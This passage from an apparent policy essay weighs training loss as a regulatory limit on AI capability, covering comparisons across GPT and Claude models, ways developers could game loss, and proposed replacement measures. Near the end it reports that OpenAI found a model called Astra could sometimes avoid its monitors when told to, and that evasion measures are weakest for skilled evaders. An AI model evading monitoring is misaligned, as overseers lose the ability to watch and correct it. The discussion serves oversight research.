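GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Under a limit on loss alone, GPT-4o and o1 would have counted as about equally capable, as would the three Sonnet models, and GPT-4.5 would have ranked above o3.

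The second objection is that a company can shift its loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the values. MMLU scores already had this problem, but it matters more when the number is meant to be used to stop someone from training a model.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if companies agreed to limit loss, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which might be the more dangerous way to gain capability. A measure that works well while nobody has a reason to manipulate it may therefore fail once companies are held to it. Most of the academic critics had worried more about whether a test measures the right concept than about how developers would behave once a limit depended on it.

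Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and share data with OpenAI and others. The case against relying on loss is convincing, but the proposed replacements also have problems. A general capability index is only as good as the tests behind it. A measure of evasion is least reliable for a model that evades it well, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid its monitors when told to try. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version.
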